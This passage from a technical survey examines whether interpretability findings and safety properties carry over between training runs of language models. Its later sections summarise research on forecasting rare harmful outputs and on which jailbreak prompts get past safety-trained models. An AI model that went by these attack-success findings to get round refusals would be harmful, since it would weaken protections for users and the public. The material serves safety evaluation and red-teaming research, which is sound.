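The best-known evidence against a shared algorithm comes from small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that such networks could learn at least two methods from the same training data. Both represent each number as an angle on a circle. In the "clock" method, the network multiplies sines and cosines to find the sum of the two angles, a + b. In the "pizza" method, it averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction (a + b)/2 or directly opposite, and computes the answer from that point. Small changes to the architecture or starting weights could change which method a network learned, and some networks used several at once.

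Chughtai and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in the same year, using a broader class of problems, the operations of mathematical groups. Their networks appeared to learn solutions from a common family, but which ones a run learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Both studies used tasks with a known, exact structure, so they do not show how often language models differ in this way between runs.

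Individual neurons in language models rarely have close counterparts in other runs. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models pretrained from different seeds and classed only 1–5% of neurons as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another run, then subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that run. The baseline is needed because a search through thousands of neurons will always find some resemblance.

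When a neuron needed an excess correlation of 0.5 to count as universal, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% three quarters of the way through. The share depends heavily on this cutoff. At the later checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

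The few universal neurons may be unusually important. When Nandan and colleagues switched them off, the models' predictions changed substantially, while switching off the others had little effect. This is surprising because the others make up about 94% of the total, and the result needs replication. Runs could also have much in common despite the low share of universal neurons. A concept can be spread across many neurons, so two runs could represent it equally well without sharing any single neuron.

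### Sparse autoencoders depend on their own seeds

Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to one recognizable property. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activation by adding up the corresponding directions, weighted by their strengths. An SAE starts from random weights, so its features can depend on its own seed as well as on the model's pretraining seed.

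In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the SAE seed. They counted a feature as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to a feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) By this standard, two SAEs shared 42% of their features on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 30% on Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation does not show that a feature will recur.

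The fraction of features shared across seeds depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with longer training and less with larger SAEs or more features active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across SAE seeds when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were active. Six statistics from a single SAE were enough to rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, so researchers can estimate which features will recur without having to train more SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes features more consistent across seeds.

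Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable features fired less often, but they were not simply noise, since they tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

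The region of activation space covered by the unstable features recurred, although the individual features did not. An SAE may have several equally good ways to divide up a region, and its seed may determine which one it learns. Similarly, a location on a map can be described equally well by distances north and east or by distances northeast and northwest.

Automated searches for circuits can also give different results when repeated on the same model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran a search three times on each of five Pythia models, with a new sample of inputs each time. Between 57% and 82% of the connections found for all five kinds of input appeared in every repetition, compared with only about 1% of those specific to one kind. Researchers comparing two pretraining seeds therefore need to repeat the analysis on one model as a control, because they could otherwise mistake the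 randomness of their tool for a difference between the models.

### Rotating one run onto another

McCann compared features across pretraining seeds, using nine PolyPythias models with 70 million parameters each. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations poorly. In most layers its explained variance was negative, so always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate. McCann then calculated the single rotation that best aligned each pair of models on a sample of text. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

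The rotations looked completely random. The distance between a rotation R and the identity I (no rotation) satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R), the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation. With d = 512, the expected distance is √1024 = 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. A direction in one run therefore says nothing about the same coordinates in another.

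From these results, McCann concludes that the runs compute the same function in rotated coordinates and that features are universal up to a rotation. The reconstruction figures are weaker evidence for the second claim than they appear, because in the bracket models an SAE also explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions of greatest variation. A stricter test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to 0.25–0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer, so much of the features' behavior still differed.

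McCann also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to shift its output, for example toward positive sentiment. Three vectors from one Pythia run changed other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original run's. This measure counts any change in the output, so a large value may reflect disruption rather than successful steering. McCann recommends rotating a vector before moving it to another model, but did not rotate the vectors in the steering experiments.

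### Subliminal learning as a test of shared structure

Subliminal learning offers a way to compare models without matching their neurons. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In the standard experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and have it write lists of numbers. They filter out anything that is not a plain list, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the effect in 2025, found it when teacher and student came from the same starting model but not when they came from unrelated models.

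Their explanation relies on the shared starting weights. Suppose that fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and that the student still has the original weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

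Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input, imitating the teacher moves the student toward the teacher's new weights or leaves it where it is. The argument fails if the student starts from other weights, because the difference between the two models then also includes everything that already set them apart.

Reordering the student's neurons would not affect transfer, because training would produce the same changes in the new order. Weak transfer between two runs therefore reflects a difference between them other than the order of their neurons.

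Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the trait passes from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights, not through meaningful ones such as a link between cats and the number nine. They added random noise to a model, then copied it to make the teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if meaningful connections carried the trait. They conclude that teacher and student must share their initial weights for the trait to transfer.

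A broader test contradicts that conclusion. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned thousands of students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They varied whether teacher and student had the same weights before pretraining, the same pretraining data, the same data order, or the same size and architecture. Control students were fine-tuned on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. For those students only, it also shows the increase over a matched control, in percentage points.

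| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
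| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every condition produced more successful students than chance would explain, so subliminal learning does not require a shared starting point. It is much weaker without one, and the medians understate the difference. For Pythia, the median of 35.3 with a shared starting point covers nearly all the students, while the median of 0.8 without one covers only the most successful fifth. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after long fine-tuning that damaged the students' general language ability.

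Shared starting weights helped in Pythia but gave no clear advantage in OLMo, where the models that shared them had seen different text. Even the same seed did not produce an equivalent model. When Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M on different hardware with its original starting weights and data order, transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. They also found that the PolyPythias models released as having different starting weights but the same data order had all started from the same weights, so they trained replacements for this experiment.

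Some of the transfer between runs probably comes from associations that both models learned from text. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as in the originals, students of the same model still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, compared with 5–36% in OLMo models. A preference carried by how often certain numbers occur does not depend on any detailed pattern in the sequence, so a model with different internals might also acquire it.

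The advantage of a shared model disappeared when the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These include the probability of the animal's name, which gives the student a more obvious signal. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 410 million. Transfer through token probabilities is therefore weaker evidence of shared internal structure.

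### What a finding on one run says about another

The more specific an interpretability finding is, the less likely it is to hold in other training runs. If a language model has induction heads or represents parts of speech, another run of the same recipe very probably does too, because these results have held across many seeds. A finding about how a model performs a particular task is a good hypothesis about other runs, but researchers have to test it by intervening in each one, since networks can reach the same answers by different methods. A finding about a specific neuron, head or direction can't be applied to another run until someone locates the counterpart in the new model.

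McCann trained an SAE on a Pythia model at step 3,000 and applied it to the same model at step 143,000, where its explained variance was −0.86. A rotation raised this to 0.73. A monitoring tool that reads particular directions could therefore fail on a later checkpoint of the same run as well as on a new run.

Locations carry over better between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because pretraining has already fixed the arrangement of neurons and heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. All three versions also began to give harmful answers on other subjects. Of 368 attention heads ranked by their contribution to this behavior, three were in the top five for every version. Restoring each version's top five heads to their original behavior lowered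 the rate of harmful answers from 39–51% to 11–23%. The test used only nine prompts, but suggests that a circuit found in one fine-tuned model is a good place to start looking in another with the same base.

Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than finding one. If an SAE has no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception in a way that an SAE trained with a different seed would have found. Repeating the search with several SAE seeds makes a negative result more convincing for that model, but it provides no information about what another pretraining run would have learned.

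## Why averages say little about rare behaviors

Averaging over a large amount of text makes a network's loss predictable, but it also hides rare behaviors. Two runs with nearly equal losses could differ by a factor of a thousand in how often they give a particular harmful answer. But rare events have statistical regularities too, which researchers have begun to use to forecast failures they have not yet observed.

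### Rare events have too little weight

Suppose a fault raises a model's loss by 10 nats on one token in a million. The mean loss rises by 0.00001. In the OpenEuroLLM experiment, the standard deviation of the loss across pretraining seeds was 0.0027, which is 270 times as large, so comparing losses would not reveal the fault. Yet a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per query will occur about 100 times in 100 million queries, and people send language models billions of queries a day.

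Rare outputs affect the loss even less than rare inputs do. Suppose a model is almost certain of the correct next token. If it moves 0.000001 of probability from that token to the start of a harmful answer, its loss on the token rises by about 0.000001. If the test data contain no prompts that elicit the behavior, the loss doesn't change at all.

Direct tests can also miss a rare behavior. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. In general, if m independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/m at 95% confidence. A million tests without a failure are therefore compatible with about 300 failures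 in the next 100 million queries.

Rare failures can also become more common after training. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that people may search for the inputs that cause them, or that deployment conditions may differ from training. An average over the training data gives these inputs almost no weight, however common they later become.

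### Typical values and mean values

The mean of a quantity can be very different from its typical value. Physicists encounter this when they average over samples of a disordered material. A sample's free energy comes from the logarithm of its partition function Z, a sum over its states that gives low-energy states more weight. There are two ways to average over samples:

quenched average = mean of log Z

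annealed average = log of the mean of Z

*Lecture Notes on the Statistical Mechanics of Disordered Systems* (2017) explains the terms "quenched" and "annealed". Quenched impurities are frozen in place, so each sample has its own partition function Z. Annealed impurities move until they reach equilibrium with the spins, so Z has to include all their possible positions.

The quenched average is never larger than the annealed one, because the mean of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the mean. The gap can be wide. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) warns that rare but large fluctuations can dominate the annealed average, which then doesn't describe a typical sample. Suppose Z is about 1 in most samples but a million in one sample out of a thousand. The mean of Z is then about 1,000, which is far from its value in any sample.

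An average can hide a phase transition. In the random energy model, a simplified spin glass, every state has an independent random energy. When a typical sample cools below a certain temperature, it freezes into a few of its lowest-energy states. *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) works out the annealed and quenched averages and finds that the annealed one shows no freezing at any temperature. The annealed average includes states with energies so low that almost no sample has them, and these states have enormous weight in the sum.

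Products of random numbers behave in the same way, as *Phase transitions in two-dimensional random Potts models* illustrates. If 100 independent factors are each equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average factor is 1, so the mean of their product is also 1. But a typical product has 50 factors of each kind and equals 0.75⁵⁰, or about 0.0000006. Only 0.3% of products reach 1. More than half of the mean comes from products with at least 75 large factors, which occur about once in 3.5 million attempts. The average of a thousand products would therefore usually be far below 1.

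The probability that a language model gives to an output is also a product, with one factor per token. Suppose one run gives a 100-token output a mean log probability of −3.0 nats per token, and another gives it −3.1. The total log probabilities, −300 and −310, differ by about 3%, but the probabilities differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the log probability is normally distributed across runs with mean −300 and standard deviation 10, its relative variance R is about 0.001, while the relative variance of the probability is e¹⁰⁰ − 1, or more than 10⁴³.

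The difference between the runs has this effect only if it keeps the same direction from token to token. If each token's log probability differed by 0.1 nats in a random direction, most of the differences would cancel, leaving a total difference of about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7 in probability. A harmful answer can also be worded in many ways, and the probability of the behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings. Differences that affect single wordings partly cancel in that sum, but a difference that affects all of them, such as a weaker tendency to refuse, does not.

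The right average for a rare behavior depends on the question. Suppose nine out of ten runs of a recipe give a harmful answer to one query in 100 million, and the tenth gives one to one query in 1,000. Averaging the logarithms of the rates gives about one in 30 million, which is close to the rate in most runs. Averaging the rates themselves gives one in 10,000. This is the right rate for calculating the expected number of harmful answers when nobody yet knows which kind of run training will produce, but it depends almost entirely on the tenth run, and a developer with only a few runs could easily miss a run of that kind.

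### Large deviations

The central limit theorem also gives little help with rare events. It states that the sum of N independent random terms with the same distribution and a finite variance is approximately normal when N is large. This holds for typical fluctuations, which grow as √N. Deviations that grow in proportion to N are far less likely and follow a different law. The probability that the average of the terms is near s is roughly

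e^(−N·I(s)),

where I(s), the rate function, is zero at the mean. Close to the mean, I(s) depends only on the variance and agrees with the normal curve. Further away, it depends on the full distribution of the terms, as *Universal and non-universal large deviations in critical systems* (2024) emphasizes.

The table compares three averages, each of 100 independent terms. The terms all have mean 0 and variance 1, so the central limit theorem gives the same prediction for all three averages.

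| Distribution of each term | Chance that the average is at least 0.2 | Chance that it is at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, like a coin toss | 2.8% | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Normal | 2.3% | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Exponential, shifted to have mean 0 | 2.8% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The coin-toss and exponential averages have almost equal chances of an ordinary deviation, but their chances of reaching 1 differ by more than 15 orders of magnitude. The coin-toss average reaches 1 only if all 100 tosses come up heads, whereas exponential terms are occasionally very large. According to *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008), the central limit theorem provides "no useful information" about deviations like these.

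The tokens of a text are not independent, which makes its rare outcomes even harder to predict from typical ones. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They gave it a fixed opening and measured the log probability and reading difficulty of 100-token continuations. Even 4.2 million ordinary samples included few extreme cases, so they adapted a method from chemical physics. It repeatedly cuts a continuation, regenerates the rest and favors more extreme versions. A later calculation corrects for this preference. With about the same number of generated tokens, the method found continuations orders of magnitude rarer.

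Both distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, and the rarest outputs arose differently from ordinary ones. Among ordinary continuations, harder text tended to be slightly less probable. But some of the hardest continuations were highly probable because the model repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. One would not have predicted this from the mean and variance of ordinary stories. The estimates for the rarest outputs are rough, since some changed by nearly their own size when Dorman and colleagues doubled the simulation's length.

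### Forecasting the worst queries

The mean and variance do not describe the tail of a distribution, but the tail can follow its own law. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of only three types of distribution, including the Gumbel distribution. A forecaster can therefore fit a curve to the most extreme cases and ignore typical ones.

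Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict failures at deployment scale from small tests. They start from a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behavior. A query that a model refuses in testing may have an elicitation probability of 0.0001 or 0.01, so failed attempts still provide information about how close the model came to showing the behavior.

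Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is a linear function of that score:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. The line is equivalent to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

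For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. Two more tenfold steps at the same rate reduce it to 1.78, so the forecast for the worst of about 100,000 queries is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. The test set may contain no query that dangerous.

The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries per substance and measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it would make a model reply with one specific harmful sentence, for several Claude models. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They also forecast the share of queries with an elicitation probability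 above a threshold, and the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce the harmful sentence.

As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to the scores of all the test queries, using only the mean and standard deviation. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
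|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These errors are large, but the extreme-value method's forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. For the share of queries above a threshold, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries slightly reduced the extreme-value method's error. The baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 because it assumed the wrong shape for the tail, which more data about typical queries did not correct.

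The third forecast matters because many small risks can add up. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when every individual elicitation probability was low.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts, which tell a model what role to play, would lead it to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, versus 0.12 for the baseline.

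All these forecasts extend at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. Each forecast is also sensitive to which queries are in the test set, because it is fitted to only ten scores. Jones and colleagues assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model. They did not give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts.

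### When the tail changes shape

A straight line fitted to the highest test scores forecasts well only if even higher scores fall on the same line. Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the forecast error when they don't. Part of the error is random noise, whose distribution is the same for every model apart from its scale. This noise usually pushes the forecast upward, which may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too high more often than too low. The rest depends on the model and can push the forecast in either direction if the tail curves away from the line.

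The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 would contain about three. When the test set contained none, its highest scores came only from ordinary attacks, and the forecast was too low.

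The same thing can happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, across user prompts marked as toxic, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Extreme value theory thus gives useful forecasts when the worst queries in deployment resemble the worst ones in testing, but fitting the test scores cannot reveal a kind of query missing from the test set.

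### Estimating rare outputs directly

Researchers can try to make rare events common enough to measure, instead of extrapolating from ordinary queries. Wu and Hilton defined a version of this problem for small transformers with one, two or four layers. The task is to estimate how often a particular token will be the model's top prediction over a given distribution of inputs. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always estimate zero.

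The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution q in which the event is common, instead of the original distribution p, and weight each occurrence by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, but q makes every input that causes it 100,000 times as common. About 100 of 1,000 samples will then produce the event. Each counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence, so they add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives an estimate of one in a million.

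Importance sampling works only if researchers can find inputs that cause the event, and this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash's probability. They therefore also tried extrapolating from a model's activations. One method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Fitting a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score was barely better than guessing a constant.

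Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found characteristic errors in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no successful input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Recombining activations wrongly assumes that the two parts are independent, and it tends to overestimate. Their own method approaches the event in stages, as one could estimate a one-in-a-million chance as six successive one-in-ten chances. It was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates were penalized equally, but recombining activations could score better when underestimates were penalized much more.

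Wu and Hilton's experiments involved single tokens and artificial inputs made of independent tokens, but later work estimates the probability of complete answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

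Angell and colleagues made such measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. Using this method, they found that the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude when they rephrased each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives.

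Importance sampling becomes harder for long outputs because the weight p(x)/q(x) is a product over tokens. Small differences between the original and altered models accumulate, and a few enormous weights can dominate the estimate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to make the event more common while keeping these weights under control. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the altered model.

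### Why an estimate may not hold for another run

An estimate of how often a rare behavior occurs applies only to the model and input distribution it was measured on. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often twelve models gave extremely long answers, and tested ten of them for highly repetitive answers. The estimated probabilities varied substantially across models and prompt distributions. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as predictions of how often users will see the behavior.

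Those models came from different recipes, so their differences do not show how much two seeds of one recipe would differ. Schwarzer and Niekum studied a much more similar pair by fine-tuning the password model to make its worst failures easier to forecast while changing it as little as possible. The fine-tuned model's next-token predictions had a KL divergence of only 0.00046 nats from the original's, but the highest probability of revealing the password fell by a factor of about 400 on average. Changing the seed may have a smaller effect, because this training targeted the worst failures. Still, the result shows that two models can nearly agree on average and differ greatly in the tail of queries.

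Extrapolating a forecast can magnify a modest difference between two runs. Suppose a second run matches the earlier example at one query in 100, with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, but reaches only 10⁻⁵ at one in 1,000, where the first run reached 10⁻⁴. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then 0.03% instead of 1.7%, about 50 times lower. Different pretraining seeds could plausibly produce such a difference, since models trained from different seeds diverge most in their predictions of rare tokens.

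The forecasting method can carry over to another run, and perhaps the straight-line form of the tail can too, but the fitted values of a and b may not. A developer who retrains a model should measure its elicitation probabilities again, even if the new run has the same loss. Testing a few hundred or a thousand queries takes very little compute compared with pretraining.

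## Which safety-relevant properties repeat across runs

A model's refusal rate on harmful requests depends partly on its training recipe and partly on chance. The prompts that get past its refusals depend much more on the individual pretraining run than on the pretraining data. Repeating fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on one pretrained model usually produces effects in the same direction, but their size and timing vary.

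### Which prompts get past refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Testers usually have only one model from each recipe, so they can't tell whether another run would have the same weak points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares runs using the 1-billion-parameter models in DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained language models. These models cover 25 data recipes, which differ in the sources, filtering and mixing of the pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, using two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

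They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets, and used a separate model to classify each response as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. The researchers correlated two models' vulnerabilities across the prompts to find out whether the same prompts get past both.

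Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of vulnerability. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the measured share is typically off by 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues removed this sampling noise with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. They split each model's responses into odd- and even-numbered ones and calculated the correlation h between the two sets of results. The reliability of all 20 responses together is then

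ρ = 2h / (1 + h),

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

r / √(ρₐ ρ_b),

where r is the measured correlation. If h is 0.90 for both models, for example, each has a reliability of 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.844.

The table gives the corrected correlations and two simpler comparisons. The "weakest tenth" is the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model, and the table shows their success rate on the other model relative to the first. A "near-certain" prompt got past a model at least nine times in ten.

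| What the two models share | Correlation | Relative success of the weakest tenth | Near-certain prompts that are also near-certain on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Prompts that often get past one run usually get past another run of the same data recipe nearly as often, so testing one model tells us something about the others. But changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations were in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

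### Difficulty that all models share

Much of the agreement between runs comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model. All the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests, and the strongest jailbreaks work on most of them. To roughly separate out this effect, we can treat the correlation between models from different data recipes, 0.779, as the share of variance common to all the models. Two copies of one pretraining run then share about 93% of the remaining 0.221, while two separate runs of the same data recipe share only about 14%.

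Chang and colleagues removed the common difficulty more directly, using 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates, which are reusable wordings that can surround any request. For each model, they estimated how well each template worked and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects to leave only what depends on the particular pairing. Copies of one run were more correlated with each other than separate runs of the same data recipe were, and on these prompts the subtraction widened that gap from 0.210 to 0.525. Copies of one run therefore agree on the effects of particular pairings as well as on which templates and requests generally succeed.

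Separate runs also disagree about which template works best. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on a copy of the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, but on a separate run of the same data recipe in 27%. Both figures are well above the roughly 1% expected from random choice among 91 templates. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a copy 2.2% of the time and on a separate run 25.3% of the time. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed on 8.9% of separate runs.

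These details are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one copy of each of the 75 pretraining runs and searched the other copies for the most similar vulnerability profile. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. For runs not included in the reference profiles, they identified the data recipe correctly in 24 of 50 cases.

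### Rerunning the same seed

Two copies of one pretraining run share both the pretraining seed and the weights before safety training. To find out which matters, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more on their own hardware, with the original seed, initial weights and data. If the seed determined a model's weak points, those of the reruns would have matched the original's almost as closely as two copies' weak points match each other.

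The three runs with the same seed agreed only slightly more than runs with different seeds. Their average correlation was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run. Small random differences in GPU arithmetic were therefore enough to remove most of the agreement that a shared seed would otherwise add. The two reruns agreed with each other only slightly more than with the original (0.851, against 0.839 and 0.842), so moving to other hardware had no clear separate effect.

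Two further runs each shared either the starting weights or the data order with the original, but not both. Models that shared only one of these correlated at 0.822, almost the same as the 0.823 for models that shared neither. Tang and colleagues' retrained Pythia model also behaved like a different run in tests of subliminal learning, although shared starting weights did strengthen that effect. For jailbreaks, the important factor is whether two models come from the same finished pretraining run, so recording a seed is not enough to reproduce a model's weak points.

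### Other sizes, safety data and judges

The result held when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for one data recipe with examples from other public sources. The difference between copies and separate runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before.

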